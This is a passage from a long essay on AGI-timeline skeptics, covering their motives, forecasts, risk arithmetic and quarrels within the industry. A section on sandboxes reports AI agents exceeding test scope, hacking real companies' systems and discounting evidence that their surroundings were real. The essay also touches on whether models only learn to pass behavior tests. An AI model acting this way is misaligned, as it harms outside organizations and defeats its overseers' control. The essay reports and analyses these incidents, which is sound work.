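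In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed that the definition of AGI and the procedure were unchanged, but two months later they dropped both. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) announced on April 27, its license runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads that phrase as the end of the AGI clause.

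The financial test still applied when Nadella dismissed self-declared AGI in February 2025. He had an obvious interest in a high standard, and his own test of 10% growth was very high. The extra output in a single year would be about a hundred times the total profit specified in the contract. OpenAI had the opposite interest, because declaring AGI early would have freed it from its obligations.

But the contract gave Microsoft a reason to want only the declaration of AGI delayed, not the technology itself. Its ideal was a system with all the abilities of AGI that did not officially count as AGI. This closely matches Nadella's position, because he hoped AI would bring enormous economic growth and objected mainly to the announcement of AGI. Of the motives considered here, this one best fits what the skeptic said. Nadella still had a good point, as the contract shows. Even with excellent lawyers,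 the two companies relied first on a profit figure and then on a panel of experts to decide what counted as AGI, and they eventually gave up trying to settle the question.

The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI has ended. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, Microsoft now profits from OpenAI mainly as a major shareholder, so it gains if investors think OpenAI has reached AGI. If Nadella keeps dismissing announcements of AGI, the old contract cannot be the reason. OpenAI also no longer has a contractual incentive to declare AGI, so Brockman's remark about having reached it did not change what the company owed Microsoft.

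### Regulation

Governments have less reason to hurry if dangerous AI is decades away, so a company that wants fewer rules benefits when people believe in long timelines. In 2024 Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, publicly attacked the bill, saying such rules rested on an illusion of existential risk. The governor vetoed it. In 2023 Mistral lobbied to weaken the European Union's planned rules for general-purpose models.

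Doubts about AGI were useful to both companies in these cases, but that doesn't mean the companies' interests produced the doubts. LeCun had published his argument for a different kind of AI two years before the California bill.

Critics accuse the other side of wanting regulation for selfish reasons, because rules can protect large companies from small ones. A compliance program that costs $10 million a year would take 10% of the revenue of a startup with annual sales of $100 million, but about 0.015% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year.

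In a warning published in September 2026, scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic wrote that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, and urged governments to act. The warning has come under suspicion as an attempt to shut out those companies' competitors. But Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, also signed it. Neither works for OpenAI or Anthropic, so that motive is a poor explanation of why they signed.

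### Financial reasons to predict AGI soon

AI companies pay employees partly in shares, which are worth more if investors expect AGI soon. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes equity packages that can make early employees billionaires. This is a far larger incentive than most skeptics have. It could explain part of the gap in views between Anthropic's staff and the public on Nobel-level discoveries, although the staff also see models and results that the public does not.

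One way to separate the two effects is to ask people who have neither the shares nor a rival company. The expert panel gives a later date than most of the skeptics, so people can evidently reach a late date without a commercial reason. But having no stake did not make the panel's past forecasts of technical progress accurate.

### Cases where belief and interest diverged

Yann LeCun's doubts about language models did not change when his interests did, which is evidence that motive does not explain them. He argued against language models in 2022 and 2024, while his employer, Meta, was spending tens of billions of dollars a year, much of it on AI. SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun’s new startup AMI Labs raises $1.03B to train world models* (2026) notes that he oversaw the development of Meta's Llama language models as head of its AI research group. His view was awkward for Meta years before his own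 startup raised $1.03 billion to train world models. He had a smaller interest even then, because his research on JEPA needed some of the same staff and computers as the language models.

Karpathy's case is weaker evidence of a commercial motive. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reported his new job five months after he posted about feeling behind as a programmer. The job cannot have caused the change of mind in that post unless he was already hoping for an offer. More likely, the change of mind made the job attractive.

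Erdil has the longest record of dated forecasts, and he made them under three employers.

| Date | Employer | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Epoch AI | 40 years until AI can do 99% of fully remote jobs, or about 2063 |
| Early 2025 | Epoch AI | 2055–2060 for US economic growth above 5% a year |
| April 2025 | Epoch AI, then Mechanize | About 20 years to full automation of remote work, or 2045 |
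| November 2026 | Google DeepMind | 2040 for full automation |

Erdil has clearly moved toward earlier dates, although the milestones differ, so the dates are not strictly comparable. He also now considers runaway progress in AI software more likely. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave it about a 10% chance over ten years, or about 3% over three years if spread evenly. He now gives it 10–20% over three years.

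Erdil's view suited his business at Mechanize. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize’s technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) describes a company that hopes to automate all knowledge work and builds simulated workplaces to train and test agents. If AI has to learn each kind of work from realistic data, as Erdil believes, customers need many such simulations. They would need far fewer if automated researchers could soon solve the problem by themselves. But Erdil already expected slow progress in 2023, well before the company existed, so the belief probably led to the business.

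We can infer less from the move to Google. IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) reports that Mechanize's co-founder Tamay Besiroglu had worked at Google DeepMind since August and that more than ten engineers had also moved there. Erdil gave his date of 2040 in November, so his new employer could have influenced him for only a few months. Still, he publicly gave a date more than ten years later than Hassabis's.

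Comparing Erdil with Matthew Barnett, his colleague at Epoch AI, is more informative. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* records a discussion in which Barnett expected US economic growth to pass 5% a year in 2035–2040, about 20 years earlier than Erdil did. They worked from much of the same data and later founded Mechanize together, so their salaries do not explain the disagreement. Erdil gave more weight to AI's poor performance on routine and physical tasks that people find easy.

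Kokotajlo, who thinks AGI is near, passes a similar test. In 2023, while he worked at OpenAI, he expected AI to be able to do almost all remote jobs within four years. He resigned in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he believed he would lose shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares back. He still expects superintelligence in 2027.

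Chollet and Knoop also acted against their interest in September 2026. Their company, Ndea, would have looked more necessary if language models had kept failing ARC's tests, but the foundation published GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% and Chollet praised the model's new ability.

### Who leaves and who stays

Motive can also affect which researchers remain at a lab to be asked for their views. Silver, Sutton's co-author on learning from experience, was one of DeepMind's first employees and led its work on reinforcement learning. Fortune (2026) reports that a new company, Ineffable Intelligence, existed by November 2025 and that Silver became a director in January 2026. Dina reports that in November 2025 LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg he was leaving Meta. Each man wanted to pursue a method that was not his employer's main one, and could raise money to do it elsewhere.

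Differences in how often people leave can greatly change the balance of opinion inside a company. Suppose 200 of a laboratory's 1,000 researchers doubt its method. If 30% of the doubters and 10% of the others leave each year, and nobody replaces them, 69 doubters and 583 others remain after three years. The share of doubters falls from 20% to 11% without anyone changing their mind. Hiring probably strengthens the effect, since people who think language models are a dead end seldom apply to a company that builds them.

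A survey of current staff will therefore overstate how convincing the company's method is to people who know it well. The same process may be why the skeptics still inside frontier companies mainly dispute how soon AGI will arrive. Someone who expects language models to reach AGI by 2040 can happily work on them in the meantime.

Some of the staff most alarmed about AGI leave too. Kokotajlo left OpenAI because he had lost confidence that it would handle AGI responsibly. Nobody has measured whether companies lose more of their most alarmed staff or more of their most doubtful.

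### Better evidence than motive

A skeptic's old forecasts are better evidence of sincerity than a list of their investments. LeCun's 2022 position paper and Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence both came years before their companies, so neither could have been written to impress those companies' investors. This makes both men more credible, though they could still be wrong.

A person's spending decisions are also some evidence of what they believe, if they would lose by being wrong. Nadella's restraint in building data centers, for example, will be expensive if the current shortage lasts.

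Recorded bets would be clearer still. A skeptic who gives AGI a 20% chance by 2030 should be willing to risk up to $4 to win $1 that it will not arrive. But someone who expects superintelligence to upend the economy, or kill everyone, has little use for winnings afterwards, so the skeptic should pay that person first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. Similarly, a skeptic could pay Kokotajlo $1,000 now and receive $3,000 in 2030 if there is no superintelligence. Leaving interest aside, Kokotajlo should accept if he puts the chance of superintelligence by then above two-thirds.

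Forecasts can also include a number that later results could contradict. In April 2025 Erdil estimated that AI would have to earn roughly $20 trillion a year to replace all remote work, about what those workers were paid. NVIDIA's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing at its average recent rate. He expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000, and said he would be surprised if the AI industry's revenue doubled every year for the next eight years. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in the year to September 2026. One company's growth in one year can't show whether he was right, but anyone can check the forecast against the industry's revenue each year without knowing who paid Erdil when he made it.

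## Whether a long timeline implies little concern about risk

Several insiders doubt that language models lead to AGI but do not dismiss the idea that AI could wipe out humanity. LeCun, the best-known skeptic, shares their doubt but does dismiss that idea, so people often assume that the two views go together.

### Two separate estimates

The risk of an AI disaster by a given date is the product of two chances:

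risk by the date = chance that dangerous AI exists by then × chance of disaster if it does

A timeline is an estimate of how likely AGI is to arrive by a given date, not of how likely it is to cause a disaster. Suppose two people both think AGI would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster. One gives an 80% chance of AGI by 2030, which makes the risk by then 8%. The other gives 20% by 2030 and 70% by 2045, which makes the risk 2% by 2030 and 7% by 2045, close to the first person's figure for 2030.

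The table repeats the calculation for other views of how dangerous AGI would be.

| Chance of disaster if AGI arrives | Early timeline, risk by 2030 | Late timeline, risk by 2030 | Late timeline, risk by 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 0.02% | 0.07% |
| 10% | 8% | 2% | 7% |
| 50% | 40% | 10% | 35% |

Someone who expects AGI late but thinks it is as likely as not to cause a disaster could put the risk of disaster by 2030 at 10%, which is higher than the 8% estimate of someone who expects AGI early but thinks it is fairly safe.

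Extra time can also lower the chance that AGI causes a disaster if it arrives, because researchers can use the time to make AI safer. Suppose AGI that arrives after 2030 has only a 4% chance of causing a disaster. The late timeline then gives a risk of 4% by 2045 (0.2 × 10% + 0.5 × 4%) instead of 7%. This is a good reason to find a long timeline reassuring, but it depends on people doing the safety work in the meantime, so it can't justify putting that work off.

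Dangerous AI may also arrive before AGI. A system that is very good at breaking into computers could do great harm even if it failed at ordinary office work.

### LeCun's reasons

In an interview published on October 1, 2026, LeCun told Forlini that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He gave fuller reasons in Seoul on October 12, according to the Korean news site iNews24:

- Present AI is not smart enough to control humanity. Outside mathematics and software, it mostly reproduces knowledge people already have.
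- Developers can fine-tune language models so that they do not give dangerous answers.
- AI improves gradually in many fields, so a system with superhuman powers will not appear suddenly.
- With suitable safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft.

LeCun's first reason applies to present AI, not to the more capable systems that AMI Labs is trying to build. For those, he would rely on safety rules in the cost function. But a planner searches for any way to lower its cost, including ways its designers did not think of. Karpathy's example of a model that earned high marks by writing nonsense shows how this can happen in training.

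Gradual progress would help, because people could notice problems while they were still small. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before weakens this argument but does not refute it. The comparison with jets is a better argument for strict standards than for a lack of concern, since flying became safe through decades of testing, regulation and accident investigation.

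LeCun also thinks the warnings do harm. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he called talk of extinction "extremely destructive" and said it was making some high school students depressed. He told Forlini that many people in AI safety have an agenda, and he blamed effective altruism, a philosophical movement with many members who worry about AI. He could be right about all of this, but a warning's effect on teenagers is not evidence about whether the warning is true.

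### Whether the sandboxes were to blame

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the company Wolf co-founded, without anyone directing them to. LeCun said such incidents were "totally preventable". The agents were supposed to be in sandboxes, environments closed off from outside systems, but he said the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". In his view, the agents did exactly what people had asked them to do.

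Four incidents at Anthropic partly support him. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes security tests in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems. The same outside partner built all four tests and told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. A correctly built sandbox would have prevented all four incidents. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

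That search can't show how often a model would misbehave if it could, because most of the transcripts probably come from work with no access to outside systems. A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is more informative. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs (about 21%), the model acted outside the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

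Nothing leaked in that case. LeCun could answer that leaving the internet on was bad design, and the institute no longer does so by default. Anthropic had also turned off the safeguards that normally restrict hacking. But many companies want agents that work on the open internet, so they can't rely on isolation for safety. They need models that stay within the task even when they could go beyond it.

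In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames a failure of operational security and two faults in the models' behavior: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In the four misconfigured tests, the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Better sandboxes would have stopped the damage, but they would not have corrected either fault.

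The incidents count against LeCun's claim that the agents only did what people asked, but they don't show that AI is likely to wipe out humanity. They were limited, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four tests.

### Other skeptics on danger

Sutskever was worried about superintelligence before he began to doubt scaling. In July 2023 he and Jan Leike started a team at OpenAI to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. They wrote in their announcement that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction. He now expects it to arrive later, but he has built his new company around safety.

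He told Patel in November 2025 that the central problem was how much power such a system would have, and that some way to limit that power would help. He had also come to think that companies should release AI gradually, because people find it hard to imagine a very powerful system they have not seen. He predicted that companies would become much more cautious once their models felt powerful. There are signs of this, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some reinforcement learning to improve safety after the recent incidents (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*).

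Erdil thinks a runaway before 2029 is unlikely but takes the possibility seriously. He and Kokotajlo agreed much more than Patel had expected. Both think the world needs a realistic plan for superintelligence and lacks one. They also think the United States should stop antagonizing China if a global treaty may be necessary. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development, whereas Kokotajlo expects people to lose control unless companies slow down substantially.

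Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how soon AI will be better than every human expert and how dangerous it would be. If both gave such AI a 30% chance of causing a disaster, a figure invented for illustration, Erdil's 20% chance of its arriving before 2029 would make the risk 6%, while Kokotajlo's chance of more than 50% would make it more than 15%. They also disagree about how well powerful AI would treat people, and about how much it matters that current models mostly seem nice. Even so, a 20% chance of such AI within about two years is enough for Erdil to want a plan.

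Karpathy expects AI to spread slowly, and this is part of his concern. He told Patel that the most likely outcome was a gradual loss of control and understanding, as people put AI systems everywhere and fewer and fewer people understood them. He imagined many competing systems, some of which might go rogue while others fought them off. He said a fear of people losing their place in the world was one reason he worked on education at Eureka Labs.

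Chollet is nearly the reverse case, since he gives an early date for AGI but has doubted the most dramatic scenario. In his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, he argued that intelligence depends on surroundings as well as a brain. He argued that most human abilities come from tools and knowledge that others have built up, so a smarter machine could not improve itself without limit. He also observed that science uses its own results to advance, yet progresses at a roughly steady rate even as the number of researchers grows rapidly. The essay argues against a sudden runaway and doesn't cover gradual harm or misuse. It also predates his recent change of mind about how soon AGI will arrive.

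Sutton differs from all of them about whether losing control would be bad. He told Patel that AI or augmented people would inevitably succeed ordinary humans. He argued that no single authority runs the world, that researchers will eventually understand intelligence and go beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power. He thinks people could regard such successors as their offspring and be proud of them. Two people can therefore agree about when AGI will arrive and what will follow, but disagree about whether it would be a disaster.

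| Person | Timeline or main doubt | View of danger |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | 2034 at the earliest, by a new method | No concern about extinction |
| Chollet | About 2030 | Argued in 2017 that a runaway was implausible |
| Karpathy | About 2035 | People could gradually lose control and understanding |
| Sutskever | 2030 to 2045 | Superintelligence could be too powerful to control |
| Erdil | Median of 2040 for full automation | The world needs a plan, but it is too early to pause |
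| Sutton | Language models are the wrong starting point | AI will succeed people, which could be good |
| Kokotajlo, for comparison | Superintelligence in 2027 | Loss of control is likely unless companies slow down |

### Evidence on whether the beliefs go together

Seven well-known people are enough to show that the combinations exist, but not how common they are. The closest study of the question is *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. In April and May 2023, it brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recruited through Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and the effective altruism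 community.

The groups read, debated and made forecasts for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two sides learned to summarize each other's arguments well, but their views hardly converged.

| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
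| AI that beats people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The groups gave almost the same chance of powerful AI by 2100, so that can't explain why the concerned group's risk estimate was more than 160 times the skeptics'. Dividing each group's median risk estimate by its median chance of powerful AI gives a rough chance of disaster if such AI exists, about 0.13% for the skeptics and 23% for the concerned group.

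But they clearly disagreed about when AI would become the main force in the world. The skeptics thought this would take another few centuries, partly because they expected AI to have trouble with physical tasks and with a long tail of work that needs people. Whether timelines and concern go together therefore depends on the milestone. People who agree about when AI will do office work may still disagree about risk, but this would be much less likely if they agreed about when it could overpower people.

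Some skeptics also objected to the idea that they were unconcerned. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants because they disagreed with each other, so the study can't measure how the beliefs are related among AI researchers in general. It also predates the advances of the past three years. One of its most useful forecasting questions was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself to new computers and avoid being shut down. The skeptics cared much more about demonstrations like this than about theory, but the answer to that question would have closed only about 5% of the gap.

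The largest survey of researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues. In late 2023 they surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, which is later than the dates most of the industry skeptics give. Yet between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. A late average date can therefore go with widespread concern, although these group totals don't show whether the researchers with the latest dates were the least worried.

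Severin Field's smaller survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found two groups, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they may be unable to control. This suggests that experts also disagree about the second probability in the formula, which a date for AGI doesn't determine.

### Whether ten years is long enough to wait

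Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, argued in 2025 that "long" timelines had become very short. People with long timelines used to think human-level AI was many decades away, if it was possible at all. Many skeptics now expect it in 10 to 20 years. Toner thinks that is still soon for governments, which would need to hire experts, learn how to test AI and agree on rules with other countries.

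A law can easily take five years from first proposal to full enforcement, and international agreements often take longer. For someone who expects AGI in 2035, a government that starts in 2030 may only just finish in time. The deadline could also fall before AGI arrives. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes the arrival of a capable system from the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. He recommends plans that would work if superintelligence came in 2027 and would still make sense if it came much later.

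The main argument for waiting is that early rules may suit the wrong technology. In 2024 LeCun compared work on controlling superhuman AI to trying to make passenger jets safe in 1925, before anyone had invented the turbojet. If he is right that AGI needs a different design, rules written for language models might not cover it.

The European Union's AI Act supports this argument. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators later had to add a chapter on general-purpose models. The final version presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The law came into force in August 2024. A month later OpenAI released o1, which performed better when it used more computing power to answer a question, and a training threshold doesn't count that power.

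The history of aviation also counts against LeCun's comparison. In 1926 the United States passed a law that let the government license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents. No one could have written safety rules for jet engines then, but licensing and accident investigation were still useful when jets arrived. Governments can do the same for AI by requiring companies to report incidents, protecting employees who raise concerns and paying for independent testing. These measures would be useful even if LeCun is right about the design, so a long timeline is a better argument against detailed technical limits than against acting at all.

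### Reassurance that depends on limited abilities

A long timeline is most relevant to risk when people think AI is safe because it can't yet do much harm. In an August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version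 made them think its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it removed nothing and that their conclusions did not change.

Limited ability stops being a protection once models improve enough, whereas good training or safeguards might keep working. How long limited ability remains a protection depends on how fast models improve, which insiders disagree about. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as in the recent trend, it grows about tenfold in a year. If it doubles every seven months, as in the older trend, it grows a little more than threefold. If Sutskever is right that progress from current methods will stall, the protection could last for years.

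Evaluators are also finding it harder to show that the limits exist. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks.

Five months later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but METR thought they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that dangerous abilities or tendencies could change suddenly as models grow. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead, partly because no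 one can easily tell whether a model is well behaved or has only learned to do well on tests of its behavior.

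## How the industry and its online culture receive dissent

LeCun spent 12 years at Meta and publicly criticized language models for several of them. His departure is the best-documented case of a large AI company parting with a senior skeptic, although most of the documentation comes from him.

### LeCun's last year at Meta

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 language model, which did worse than competing models. LeCun told the Financial Times that when the model's misleading test scores came to light, Mark Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI organization, as quoted in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. In June Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which prepares training data, and put Scale's 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence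 Labs. After the reorganization, LeCun reported to Wang instead of Meta's chief product officer, Chris Cox, according to Fortune (2025).

Meta began cutting about 600 AI jobs that fall, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported. In mid-November LeCun confirmed on Facebook that he was leaving to found a company.

He gave several reasons. He called Wang "young" and "inexperienced" in research, and said of the new arrangement, "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do." But he also said that Wang was not directing his work, according to the news aggregator Particle News. He complained that product teams had passed over his researchers' new ideas in favor of safe, proven ones. He described the new division's recruits as "completely LLM-pilled", or wholly committed to large language models, and was sure that many people at Meta, "including perhaps Alex", wished he would stop calling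 such models a dead end. Staying, he said, had become "politically difficult". In December he told a conference that Silicon Valley was "completely hypnotized" by generative models and that research like his had to move elsewhere, in his case to Paris (Fortune (2025)).

Meta has said much less. A spokesperson confirmed LeCun's departure to Business Insider and said Meta would partner with his new company, but gave no details, according to Briefly's *Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, is walking away after 12 years*. When outsiders could not reproduce Llama 4's published scores, Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle had blamed differences between cloud services. Windows Central reports that Zuckerberg seemed very interested in LeCun's world models but spent the money on the new division.

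Olson (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg Picks Groupthink Over AI Godfather*, argued that a scientist who thinks the industry is chasing the wrong breakthrough won't last long at a company trying to catch up. But LeCun stayed for three years after ChatGPT came out, keeping his title and criticizing language models throughout. He has not said that anyone ordered him to stop, and he is partly guessing about what his colleagues wanted. By his account, the company let him speak but gave resources and authority to people who disagreed with him. A company whose main product had fallen behind might have done the same without being hostile to dissent.

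### Reactions to Karpathy's decade

Karpathy's interview with Patel in October 2025 reached a much larger audience than most technical arguments about AI, and many people treated it as financial news. In *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?*, Roytburg (2025) quotes the head of a prediction-market company, who wrote that if the interview didn't pop the bubble, "nothing will". The podcast host John Coogan noted that Sutton had called language models a dead end only weeks earlier, and said the technology community was "experiencing whiplash".

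Karpathy replied on X that ten years "should otherwise be a very bullish timeline for AGI". He had called his estimate five to ten times more pessimistic than many public predictions, which implies that those predictions put AGI only one or two years away. Elon Musk, for example, expected it in 2025 or 2026. But Hassabis, who heads a leading laboratory, had said five to ten years that March, so Karpathy's estimate was pessimistic mainly by the standards of social media and the boldest executives.

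The estimate was also poor evidence of a bubble, because the date of AGI does not settle whether investors make money.

Musk responded by challenging Karpathy to a programming contest against Grok 5, the next model from Musk's company xAI. Karpathy said he would rather work with it than compete against it. The contest would have been a poor test of their disagreement, because Karpathy had complained that AI models work unreliably on unusual code, which one impressive performance would not disprove.

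The blogger thezvi went through Karpathy's interview claim by claim. Karpathy had guessed that knowledge work makes up 10–20% of the economy. Thezvi found an estimate that 31% of American workers did such work in 2010, which would make AGI's economic effect larger than Karpathy supposed. The figures are not quite comparable, because some knowledge workers have to be on site. Karpathy had also said that data, hardware and algorithms must all advance together. Thezvi proposed a thought experiment in which developers keep one ingredient, such as the network's design, as it was in GPT-3 but update everything else. A result much better than GPT-3 would show that progress can continue when one ingredient lags.

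He was less persuasive about the problems Karpathy called hard. He suspected that several were a "skill issue", gamers' slang for blaming the player rather than the game, and joked that he would charge at least $100 million to solve one. He admitted that researchers had presumably tried his first ten ideas. But he accepted Karpathy's trouble with coding agents as evidence for longer timelines and agreed that 2025 was too early to be the year of agents. He suggested 2026, which fits what happened to programming.

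### The vocabulary of the camps

Much of the argument takes place on X and similar sites, in slang that newcomers may find hard to follow. Someone who is "AGI-pilled" has become convinced that AGI is close and will change nearly everything. The term comes from the film *The Matrix*, in which a red pill lets the hero see the world as it really is. A "doomer" expects AI to cause a catastrophe. "Cope" is an argument that someone supposedly believes only because the truth is too unpleasant.

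Labels such as "doomer" conflate how soon AGI will come with how dangerous it will be. While LeCun was still at Meta, a Threads user asked him whether Anthropic's Dario Amodei was a doomer, a hyper (someone who exaggerates what AI can do) or both. LeCun replied, "He is a doomer, but he keeps working on 'AGI'", The Decoder reported. He could see only two explanations, that Amodei was dishonest or corrupt, or that he had a "huge superiority complex". Anthropic says that others will build powerful AI anyway, so it is better to have cautious developers at the front. A critic could reject this reasoning and still accept that Amodei believes it.

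The slang also shifts the discussion from AI to the speaker's state of mind. When a skeptic says that models are unreliable on long tasks, others can check by measuring their reliability, but the reply "cope" offers nothing to measure. LeCun's terms for the other side, "hypnotized" and "LLM-pilled," have the same fault.

Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who covers AI risk, describes the dispute more usefully, as four main disagreements between AGI "bulls" and "bears". One is about why AI does so much better on clean, well-specified tasks than on messy real ones, and whether that gap will last. He thinks the best attempts to measure the gap are still odd experiments, such as a real café and a shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. A bull and a bear could agree far more easily on what would count as success in the café than on whether someone is "coping".

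### Harsh words from the skeptics

In his October interview with Forlini, LeCun called Amodei "completely deluded" and, later, "crazy". He called effective altruism "super toxic" and said its followers in AI labs suffered from "paranoia". He also pointed out that Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two philanthropies linked to the movement. Amodei denies being an effective altruist.

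Some of the distress LeCun mentioned is real. The Financial Times had reported that staff at several AI laboratories and the UK's AI Security Institute had sought counseling or taken time off because they feared their work could do serious harm. Their distress doesn't show that the fear is irrational, since people also become distressed by real dangers.

On November 22, LeCun wrote on X that Amodei had been "hyping the dangers" since GPT-2 so that governments would outlaw open-weight models and leave him in control. LeCun called this "a new form of medieval obscurantism" and compared it to the Ottoman Empire's ban on printing in Arabic, according to Faisal (2026) in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*. Anthropic says it never sought a ban on open-weight models.

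GPT-2's history partly supports LeCun. In February 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was then a senior research executive, held back the full model because people might use it to mass-produce deceptive text. Researchers at Cornell later scored the credibility of the model's text out of ten. The full model scored 6.91, and a version about half its size, which OpenAI had released in August, scored 6.72, according to 韩海洋 (2026), in *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人*. Holding back the full model after August therefore achieved little. The scores don't show that either version was harmless, or what Amodei's motives were.

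### Old statements that come back as new

LeCun was responding to a video from July 2023 in which Amodei told a Senate committee that once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer monitor users or withdraw access. The video was circulating again in November 2026 during a new argument about open models.

Skeptics' old statements also resurface. On October 3, 2026, Afifi-Sabet chose Chollet's June 2024 remark about OpenAI delaying AGI as TechRadar's quote of the day. By then, Chollet had shortened his own timeline and praised OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A reader who saw only the quotation would have thought him much more hostile to current methods than he was.

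The coverage of Karpathy is more misleading. In mid-2026, Wallstreetcn's *Karpathy最新Agent观点* presented a talk as his latest view of agents. In the talk, he says that agents are easy to demonstrate but take a decade to turn into products, that independent developers are ahead of the large laboratories, and that people building agents probably don't need reinforcement learning.

The talk was about three years old. Video Highlight's *Andrej Karpathy on Why you should work on AI AGENTS!* summarizes the talk and credits two posts on X. The ID number of a post on X encodes the time of posting. Dividing the number by 2<sup>22</sup> gives the milliseconds since a fixed moment in November 2010. Both posts date to June 24, 2023, so Karpathy must have given the talk by then.

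The talk's content was badly out of date by the time it resurfaced, around June 2026. In 2023 a small team could plausibly be ahead of OpenAI in building agents, because the laboratories had not yet worked on them for long. By 2026 the laboratories were selling the leading coding agents and relied on reinforcement learning to train them. That June, Karpathy wrote of Claude Fable 5 that working software "increasingly comes out on a tap", a remark Willison recorded.

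If the decade he mentioned in his 2023 talk was a forecast, it ends in 2033, and the one he gave Patel ends in 2035. Between the two, the end date slipped by about two years while a little over two years passed, so by his own reckoning useful agents had come hardly any closer.

### The alarm of November 2026

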